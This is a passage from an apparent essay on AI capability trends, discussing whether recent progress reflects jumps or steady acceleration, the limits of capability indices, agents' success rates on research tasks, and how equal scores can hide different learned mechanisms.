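Newer figures suggest a further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on a METR investigation at Anthropic in November 2026, reports that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models. With public models alone, according to the commentary, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The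 same progress can therefore look like a jump or a steady acceleration, depending on which models are included.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every unit means the same amount. Without such a scale, we can't say that one improvement is bigger than another. Stretching part of the axis can turn a straight line into a sudden climb, so the shape of capability curves is weak evidence about anything inside the models.

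### What a smooth trend can hide

Suppose an index averages a hundred abilities, and each ability appears suddenly when some mechanism forms. If ten appear each year at even intervals, the index rises by ten points a year in almost a straight line, even though each ability arrives in a jump. The line would look much the same if all hundred abilities improved gradually.

Results for separate tasks show some of this unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Broken down by type of work, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These figures are still averages over many tasks, and they don't show how the agents did the work.

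Systems with equal scores can also use different mechanisms. *Clustering and Alignment* describes two algorithms that transformers learn for modular addition, called "Clock" and "Pizza". If two networks had each perfected a different one, a test of their answers alone would not tell them apart. Conversely, the pace of progress can change without any change of mechanism. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace partly to growing spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

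A smooth rise in the index counts against one version of the threshold view, in which a single new mechanism quickly improves performance in nearly every domain. Such a mechanism should raise most benchmark scores at about the same time, making the index jump. A smooth rise is still compatible with a general mechanism that formed slowly, or one that formed early but took years to displace the heuristics around it.
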